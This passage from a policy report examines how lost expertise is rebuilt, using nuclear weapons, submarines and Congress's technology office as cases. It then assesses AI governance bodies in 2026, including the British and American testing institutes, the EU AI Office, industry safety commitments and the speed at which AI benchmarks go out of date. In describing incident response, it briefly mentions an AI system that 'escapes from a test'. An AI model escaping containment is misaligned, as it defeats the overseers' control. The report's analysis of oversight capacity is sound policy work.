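Keeping production going might still have cost more than letting it lapse. If the lapse lasted 15 years, the $69 million overrun equals $4.6 million a year, and NNSA probably could not have run a specialised plant for that. This calculation excludes the price of the new plant, which would strengthen the case for keeping the old one. But stopping production may have been reasonable, and NNSA's clearer mistake was restarting late.

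### British submarines after Vanguard

One shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, builds all of Britain's nuclear submarines. For three decades its designers moved straight from one class to the next, because the first boats of successive classes entered service eight to ten years apart. But the first Astute, an attack submarine, came 16 years after the first Vanguard, which carries nuclear missiles.

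*The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Ministry of Defence, explains why such gaps are hard to bridge. Noise control, radiation shielding and the fitting of heavy machinery into a tight hull have no close equivalent in surface ships. Engineers with these skills easily find other jobs and rarely come back once settled. The few people able to lead a whole submarine design take 10 to 15 years to develop.

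RAND's 2011 review, *Learning from Experience*, describes the restart. Employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had filled the gap by building an oil tanker and amphibious ships for the navy, which kept some people in work but gave them little practice with problems specific to submarines. When the ministry signed the Astute contract in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the Vanguard class. The ministry had also cut its own team at the yard from 50 people to four, so it was slow to notice that anything was wrong. By August 2002 the programme was more than three years late.

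Britain recovered the ability partly with American help. In 2003 the ministry arranged for about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, to help finish the design. About a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, taught the yard's staff newer ways of building a hull in sections, and helped write a master plan. One of them became director of the project. This was possible because a close ally had kept its own designers at work, and a country that loses a rarer skill may find nobody to help recover it.

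By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract, and the first boat was 57 months late. The gap does not explain all of this. The ministry had given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, at a price that looked unrealistically low. The yard changed owners three times in under five years, and new design software raised costs when everyone had expected it to save money. Inflation was also higher than the contract assumed. Schank and colleagues thought it would be difficult to isolate the effect of the gap, and the 2011 review does not try. It argues that the ministry's mistake was failing to allow for the cost of rebuilding lost skills, which is a different mistake from letting the gap happen.

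The studies disagree about suppliers. The 2005 study found that companies had been available to supply the Astute after the gap, and that the yard had replaced the few that dropped out. According to the 2011 review, many approved suppliers had left the industry and finding new ones delayed the design. Both may be right, since replacing a supplier can take a long time even when other companies are available.

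### Keeping a core team or rebuilding one

RAND proposed that Britain pay a core group of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen to work on submarines continuously. A new missile submarine would need about 750 people at its peak, and the core group would train the rest. Some specialities would need only a few people, and marine and systems engineering would need about two dozen each. The ministry would have to spend roughly £15 million a year on the core group's work when no new class was on order.

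Finding useful work for a core team of submarine designers is harder than paying them. They could improve the Astute design from one boat to the next, but that mostly exercises skills in electronics and combat systems. Studies of future submarines use the neglected skills, such as hull design, but they occupy only 25 to 50 people, and the designers don't learn what they got wrong if the boat is never built. The core team would probably still lose some of its ability, though much less than if it had dispersed.

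The United States faced the same choice a little later. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, compared keeping designers through a gap with letting them go and rehiring. They assumed that the next design would start in 2014 and take 15 years. RAND's full report gives the results for the two American yards that design submarines:

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
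|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep for the lowest cost | 800 | 1,050 |
| Saving compared with letting staff go and rehiring | 10% | 36% |
| Further saving if the design starts in 2009 and takes 20 years | 17% | 22% |

At Electric Boat, letting the staff go would also add about three years to the design. The number of staff to keep includes people who would have had work anyway. The Navy's own design group would need another $30–35 million a year to stay together. The cheapest option in the table is to start the design early and take longer over it. This would give the designers real work, but the submarine might be out of date when it sailed.

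These results favour keeping people, but they depend on information from the two yards, which would have received the money. They also assume that the Navy will order another submarine. If that is uncertain, the saving at Electric Boat could easily disappear, because the Navy would pay for the idle years whether or not it later needed the team.

An earlier study, RAND's *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (1994), compared shutting down American submarine production and restarting it later with continuing at a low rate. RAND acknowledged that delaying new boats might save a good deal at first, but estimated that shutting and reopening Electric Boat would cost about £1 billion, mostly for rebuilding and retraining the workforce. It recommended building one more submarine to bridge the gap, and the Navy did.

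### A break-even calculation

Whether a core team is worth its cost depends on how likely it is that anyone will need it. The basic comparison is

yearly cost of the team × years in the gap < chance of need × cost avoided by having the team

and the team pays for itself when the left side is smaller. Dividing the left side by the cost avoided gives the break-even chance, which is the lowest chance of need that justifies keeping the team.

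In the British case, supporting a core team would have cost £15 million a year. Sixteen years passed between the first boats of the two classes, but designers were busy for part of that time, so ten years is a better guess at how long the team would have needed support. Nobody knows how much of the £1.35 billion Astute overrun the team would have prevented, so the table uses several estimates.

| Share of the overrun prevented | Cost avoided | Break-even chance, 10-year gap (£150m) | Break-even chance, 16-year gap (£240m) |
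|---|---|---|---|
| All | £1,350m | 11% | 18% |
| Half | £675m | 22% | 36% |
| A quarter | £338m | 44% | 71% |
| A tenth | £135m | not worth it | not worth it |

Given the other causes of the overrun, a quarter seems more plausible than a half. On that assumption, a ministry that thought it more likely than not that it would order a new class of submarine should have paid to keep a core of designers through a ten-year gap. To pay for 16 years, it would have needed to be fairly sure of the order. Britain intended to keep a submarine fleet, so it was very likely to need the designers, and £15 million a year would probably have been worth paying.

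Keeping 200 designers in Barrow could not by itself have saved the £1 billion that RAND gives for restarting Electric Boat, because that figure covers a whole American shipyard, including its production workers. The cost avoided must also be less than the full cost of rebuilding, since even a good core team has to recruit and train hundreds of people when work resumes.

The ministry would pay for the team years before it saved anything. At the 3.5% annual discount rate the British Treasury uses for public projects, ten yearly payments of £15 million are equivalent to about £176 million at the end of the gap. If the team prevented half the overrun, this would raise the break-even chance from 22% to 26%. Counting the cost of delay would lower it. The navy had to manage without a new submarine for almost five years, and neither the table nor the overrun includes a cost for that.

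Delay matters even more for a body that responds to emergencies, which may come in any year. Such a body can use a yearly version of the rule:

yearly cost of the team < chance of an emergency each year × (rebuilding cost avoided + harm avoided by being ready)

If a team costs £15 million a year and being ready would avoid only £675 million in rebuilding costs, the team is worth keeping when the chance of an emergency is above 2.2% a year. If being ready would also prevent £5 billion of damage, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. For any body that guards against catastrophe, the threshold therefore depends mostly on the harm avoided, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation. An analyst should also check that the core alone could do some good in the first weeks. The US bank regulator's 218 specialists could do so in 2008, but a core that can only train recruits would avoid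 much less harm.

The retention rates from earlier sections help show when a lapse has gone far enough to matter, but they do not give the cost of rebuilding. At 85% a year, about 9% of a knowledge stock survives a 15-year lapse, but that figure doesn't show whether recovering the rest will take six months or ten years. Past restarts are a better guide to the cost.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

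Congress also lost a source of expert advice when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. OTA had advised legislators on science and technology since 1974. It had about 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and published roughly 750 studies. Several covered catastrophic risks and ways to limit them, including the effects of nuclear war, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and international safeguards on nuclear material. Critics complained that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The new Republican majority also wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first.

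The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) reports are still online, but Congress lost the staff who wrote them and their way of working. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, with equal numbers from each chamber, oversaw the office. For each major study, OTA convened a panel of outside experts and interested parties. Its reports set out options without recommending one, so members of either party could use them. Legislators with questions could also phone someone who had spent two years on the subject.

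Congress never repealed the law that created OTA and could reopen it by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the proposal failed. Instead, GAO developed a replacement. It tried one technology assessment in 2002, on using biometrics at borders, and then produced roughly one a year. In January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team of about 50 people, which more than doubled in size within a few years. The team has assessed the use of AI in medicine and, in 2024 and 2025, several aspects of generative AI.

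By 2026 this team has replaced much of OTA's ability to explain a new technology to Congress, and its two-page briefings address the old complaint about slowness. But it works for the head of GAO and lacks a board of legislators like OTA's, which gave both parties a stake in the studies. Its staff also audit federal science programmes, so its headcount overstates how much assessment it can do. A 2019 review for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration nevertheless preferred strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service to reviving OTA. Adding people to an established agency is also cheaper than creating a new one, but it leaves the team dependent on GAO's budget. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting that budget by almost half, though Congress did not adopt the cut.

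The 24 years between OTA's closure and the GAO team's creation are a poor measure of how hard it was to restore Congress's ability to assess technology, because for most of that time Congress was not trying. Time to recovery is a good measure of lost expertise only if it is counted from when someone with money and authority wants the expertise back.

A break-even calculation is also impossible here. Congress saved about $530 million over those years, at OTA's old budget, but nobody knows the cost of the bad decisions that better advice would have prevented. OTA's supporters credit one study, of the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers, with saving $368 million, which would have paid for the office for almost 17 years. That is their best example, and it is a poor guide to a typical year. Still, OTA needed to prevent only $22 million of waste a year to cover its cost, a tiny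 fraction of federal spending, so an advisory body like it can easily be worth keeping even if it has no way to prove it.

### Restarts that go well

Fogbank and Astute are famous because they went wrong. Auditors investigate late programmes, newspapers report on them, and governments commission studies of them, but people seldom write a report when a team resumes work after ten years and finishes on time. An analyst who collects published cases will therefore overestimate the average cost of a restart.

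GAO's study of Fogbank is an example of this selection. GAO reported that NNSA faced numerous technical challenges in refurbishing two types of weapon, and it chose to examine two of the most significant. The W76 has many other parts, and the study does not show how many of them NNSA remade without trouble. Press coverage added to the effect. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, Lewis (2009) complained that a *Los Angeles Times* story had used a minor delay to a different component to revive worries about Fogbank that NNSA had already resolved. People who wanted new weapons and facilities had a reason to keep the story alive, and their opponents had a reason to play it down.

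The United States resumed nuclear testing smoothly after a pause of almost three years. It had stopped at the end of October 1958 under an informal moratorium with the Soviet Union and Britain. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States carried out an underground test in Nevada two weeks later. The laboratories had stayed open, their designers had kept working on new weapons, and the test site still existed. Larger atmospheric tests took until the following April to organise, so the country had not kept all of its testing ability ready. American inspectors similarly resumed their visits to Russian bases in April 2011, after a break of about 16 months.

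Both pauses were short, and the people mostly stayed in related work. By contrast, Fogbank had lost its staff and its plant, and Barrow had lost three-quarters of its workforce. Four cases are too few to prove which difference mattered, but they fit the earlier evidence that departures do more damage than a pause of a few years.

A better estimate of restart costs would start from a list of lapsed abilities compiled before anyone knew how the restarts would go. No such list seems to exist, so an analyst has to use judgement to account for successful restarts missing from the evidence. Suppose one restart in three goes badly enough for a core team to save £675 million, and a team would save nothing on the others. The expected saving is then £225 million per restart. If the team costs £15 million a year over a ten-year gap, keeping it breaks even when the chance of needing the ability again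 is 67%, compared with 22% if it saved £675 million on every restart.

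## Taking stock of AI governance bodies in 2026

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and the European Commission decided to create an AI Office two months later. All three are too young to have gone through a long quiet period, so they offer no example of expertise lapsing and being rebuilt. An estimate of how long their expertise will last must therefore start from what they have now.

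AI governance capacity has six main parts. Model testing means setting an AI system tasks, often before its release, to find out what harm it could do and whether its safeguards work. Standards turn what testers learn into methods that other people can follow. Incident response means working out what happened when a system causes harm or escapes from a test, and getting the right companies and agencies to act. Legal enforcement needs investigators who can demand documents and impose penalties, and negotiation needs diplomats who understand the technology. These five all depend on the sixth, working access to AI companies, because someone who cannot run an unreleased model can only test what the public already has.

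No single body does all six. The British and American institutes mainly test models and develop ways of testing them. The EU office can enforce a law. Diplomats negotiate, and the institutes advise them. The US Commerce and State departments jointly hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

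### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reports that it simultaneously stopped working on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. The institute's website describes it as a directorate of the science department. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could merge or close it without new legislation.

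The British institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios differ because Transformer includes a loan in the American total, and both imply that the British institute has roughly $80–90 million a year, or £60–67 million. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the old rate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

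The institute's leadership has changed, but some of its senior people have stayed. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has now operated under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, and through one change of governing party.

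Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is some evidence that the British institute has greater skill or better access, but the American centre might have reported its findings privately.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department. Its tasks come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and puts the Commission in charge of supervising companies that make general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these enforcement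 powers.

The Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office in 2025. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it is a poor guide to how many people could test a model. The Commission funds the office from its wider budget and chose Lucilla Sioli, one of its own career officials, as the first head.

A new government in one member state cannot abolish the office's tasks, because changing the Act requires a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. Together they can still weaken the Act, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The law requires someone to supervise the companies, but it cannot guarantee that the supervisors understand the models.

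### The American institute and the cuts of 2025

President Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and Congress never passed a law to establish it. Meyer reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to work with it by early 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not. The institute and its British counterpart tested models together before release.

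President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute stayed open, but its leaders left. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had resigned at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February. Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. She had an obvious interest in thinking so, but the government had been short of AI specialists for years.

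Two weeks later, reporters learned of planned mass dismissals. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) puts the number at 497 NIST employees, about one in seven. All were on probation, which usually covers a federal employee's first year, when dismissal is easiest. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

The administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government, and Axios reported at the time that nobody knew whether the institute's staff were targets because of their work or because they were easy to fire. But their work had also lost political support. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff had not been invited.

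Frazier argues that removing NIST's experts makes any policy harder to carry out, including the president's own, because NIST carries out policies set by others. He is answering supporters of the layoffs who might say that AI would progress faster without cautious officials. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under Biden, made a similar point to Axios. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" at his confirmation hearing.

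The cuts that followed were apparently much smaller than planned. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about AI risk, reports that 73 staff were cut, 15% of the planned number, but it is a weak source for such a figure. The 73 were spread across NIST, where a semiconductor programme also employed many people on probation. Frazier therefore overstates the possible loss by describing everyone facing dismissal as an AI expert.

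The threat alone could have done some harm. ACDA, the former arms control agency, began losing its best people well before its merger. Frazier expected the insecurity to discourage other AI experts from working for the government. No published figures show how many of the institute's staff the threat led to resign, or how many candidates it led to withdraw.

### A new name and a narrower remit

In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The administration wanted it to help American companies compete, not to act as a regulator. Under a plan published that July, it was also to examine Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

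The centre kept testing models after its name changed. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. The centre now had agreements with all the leading American developers, including Musk's xAI, which had stayed out in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, which is more than one a month since it began as an institute.

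Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. So the centre lost less expertise in its 2025 reorganisation than the State Department's arms control offices lost in theirs in 2005.

The director's post has been much less stable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The administration had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models.

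Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, suggested in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had forced out both men. But Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) cites a Commerce Department official who said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by early November, when ABC News also reported that the centre had lost other staff.

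### The halt in publishing

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order.

The order itself, dated 2 June, is public. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the order's instruction to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

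Official pages show that the halt was not complete. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July and published its findings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), a joint study of another Chinese model, followed later that month. In his letter, Khanna cites that study but complains that the centre no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. ABC News nevertheless reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The most likely explanation is that officials restricted publication in June, made exceptions for some work on Chinese models in July, and had not lifted the restriction by November.

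The administration had a security reason. The *Journal*'s sources described growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed public assessment might help attackers choose a model. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does, as Budd, a Republican, acknowledged in his letter.

Budd still wanted the centre to publish what it could, because outside researchers and companies build on its findings. Publication also helps preserve expertise, because outsiders can find mistakes in a published assessment and successors can learn from it after the original team has left. Successors can learn from a classified report only if they have clearance and know it exists. If their work is classified, scientists who want it to be read may also prefer to work elsewhere.

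### Tested but not consulted

The centre's biggest difficulty in 2026 was that senior officials could ignore it. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration restricted both that summer. Transformer found little sign that the results had affected the decision, which came out of a contest among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House also introduced "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that manages access to some advanced models. The centre was not on Gold Eagle's list of participating agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

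By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the president prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but while ACDA's influence also depended on its director's direct access to the president, the law provided that access, and the centre's arrangement is informal.

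### The September Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

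Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in mid-October.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

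| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

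The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had asked in October for federal safety standards and independent testing.

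There is a practical case for the administration's approach. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and the companies could hire auditors within four weeks, whereas a new regulator would need years to recruit. The Accord will probably increase the number of people paid to examine AI systems. But these examiners will work for the companies or for firms the companies hire, and none of the five promises adds anyone to the government's staff. Officials who receive an auditor's report will need enough expertise of their own to notice what it leaves out. The six companies will also recruit from the same small group of specialists as the public institutes.

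### Expertise outside government

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

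OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside experts of this kind could be as useful in a future emergency as the think-tank specialists and former officials were in the New START talks. They also learn things about company systems that few officials get to see. But there are few such experts, and METR works with both companies, so independent scrutiny of both would weaken if METR lost a few senior people.

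Unlike American bank examiners, who have a legal right to be in the banks they examine, METR and the other assessors rely on agreements that private companies could presumably end or decline to renew. An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to soften a report, even if the company never asks it to.

If a company withdrew access, the assessors would still have their testing methods and remember how the company worked. But they would no longer see its new models or internal records, and their contacts inside the company would become less useful as people changed jobs. Some assessors would probably leave for jobs where they could keep working with the newest systems. An arms control expert outside government could stay fairly current by reading treaties and talking to officials, but an AI evaluator without access soon has only old and public models to study.

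The British and American public institutes have a similar weakness, because they depend on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. If a company refused, they would have to wait until it released the model. The EU can demand access by law, which gives companies a reason to cooperate willingly and so helps evaluations go well, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### How the AI bodies compare with ACDA

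| | ACDA | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1961 (closed 1999) | November 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Legal protection | Its own law | None of its own | None of its own | Tasks set by the AI Act |
| Staff | Up to 250 posts | More than three times the American centre's | Less than a third of the British institute's | More than 125 in 2025 |
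| Yearly funding | $61 million in 1995 | About $80–90 million before the October 2026 increase | $10–15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Main work | Constant for decades, then much rarer | Constant | Constant, with less published since June 2026 | Supervising companies, with enforcement powers due from August 2026 |

ACDA had operated for nearly 40 years when it closed, and some of its staff had worked there for more than 25. Nobody at the AI institutes has worked there for more than about three years. The institutes have few former staff to call back in an emergency, and they have had little time to establish routines that would outlast the people who devised them. The American institute was also easier to cut in 2025 because it was so new that most of its employees were still on probation.

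**Legal protection.** Closing ACDA took an act of Congress and a fight that lasted years. Ministers or a president could close either national AI institute much faster. Two American proposals would make the centre harder to close. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House spending rule allows. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors, but by July 2026 it had little chance of passing in that Congress.

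A law would help the centre recruit, since candidates could expect the job to last. But a law can keep an office open without keeping its staff, as the State Department's 2025 layoffs showed. Raising the centre's budget might preserve more expertise than a law without extra money. In 2026 the centre has $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a federal technology loan. ACDA had at least four times as much in 1995, before adjusting for inflation.

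Few private employers competed for arms control specialists. When they left ACDA, they often moved to another part of the government, so the government kept their expertise. AI specialists can leave for companies that pay far more. Frazier reports that Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration, blamed the federal shortage on much higher private wages. People also move the other way, as Christiano did, and bring recent knowledge of the companies with them. But others will have learned from Burns's removal that they can lose a government job because of a former employer.

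**Frequency of real work.** Skill decay from lack of practice is a small risk for AI testers for now, because they have a new model to examine every few weeks. By comparison, the State Department's arms control negotiators spent only a few weeks a year at talks by 2004. The British institute also compares open models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones, and runs large experiments on how AI persuades people. Turnover and political decisions are much larger risks, especially in the United States, where three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026.

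A political decision could still leave the American centre's expertise unused. If the June order moves most testing to the security agencies, the centre could keep its budget but lose its best work, as the arms control bureau did. Those agencies would then need the expertise themselves. One of them, CISA, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, and planned to hire about 300 in 2026. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that members of Congress asked government auditors in August 2026 to examine the effects, because little was known about how CISA had replaced the expertise of the staff who left.

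## Estimating how long AI governance capacity will last

Studies of firms hardly measure how knowledge becomes obsolete, but obsolescence is a serious problem for an AI testing team because companies keep replacing the systems it knows about. Lockheed built much the same airliner for 14 years, whereas a leading test of AI coding ability went from being the standard measure to being misleading in 18 months.

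### How quickly AI tests go out of date

That test, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an older test and removed the faulty ones. Developers soon began quoting scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected correct answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions, so its training data must have included them. A score could therefore rise just because a model had been trained on more of the test. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also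 labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI told developers to use another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on this test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, so an official who learned in March to trust SWE-Bench Pro would have been relying on withdrawn advice by August.

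METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has had a similar problem. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. In January 2026 it released a larger set of tasks because models were outgrowing the old one. METR (2026) acknowledged then that few of the new tasks were beyond the latest models, and its February progress report (METR, 2026) called the set nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on one result. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra guessed over 100 hours.

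METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

These are well-known cases, and less famous tests may last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests of language models and counted a test as saturated when the five best models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Twenty-nine were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. If the younger tests were a year old on average, about 57% of tests stay useful for a year. The older group implies that at least 85% stay useful each year. This probably overstates how long tests last, because the sample left out tests without up-to-date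 results, and developers stop running tests that are no longer informative. The trend with age is also not statistically significant.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to how well the tests held up, although only four of the 60 were private. Larger tests held up better, and tests written by experts may too. A public institute can therefore design a test to last somewhat longer, but it should still expect to replace it.

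### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold reflects the technology of 2023. In July 2025 people already saw it as outdated, and France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it put a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming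 test*). The threshold was therefore in dispute for at least a year before the Commission could enforce the rules.

A compute threshold can also be set too high. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. If the Commission had raised its threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, most of the year's Claude models would have fallen below it.

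Anthropic (2026) suggests in its June policy framework that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do, because training a dangerous model may come to require less computation. Regulators would then depend on capability tests, which also go out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories pace their progress partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic a month later that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the next stage, where it learns skills such as writing code. Officials who became expert in pretraining loss might soon have to learn another measure.

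### Knowledge that lasts longer

Methods tend to outlast the tests built with them. METR has changed its tasks several times but still scores them by how long a human would take. What OpenAI's staff learned about faulty tests while auditing SWE-bench Verified was still useful after that benchmark had lost its value, because they audited SWE-Bench Pro in much the same way. AI has also not made skill in designing evaluations redundant. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

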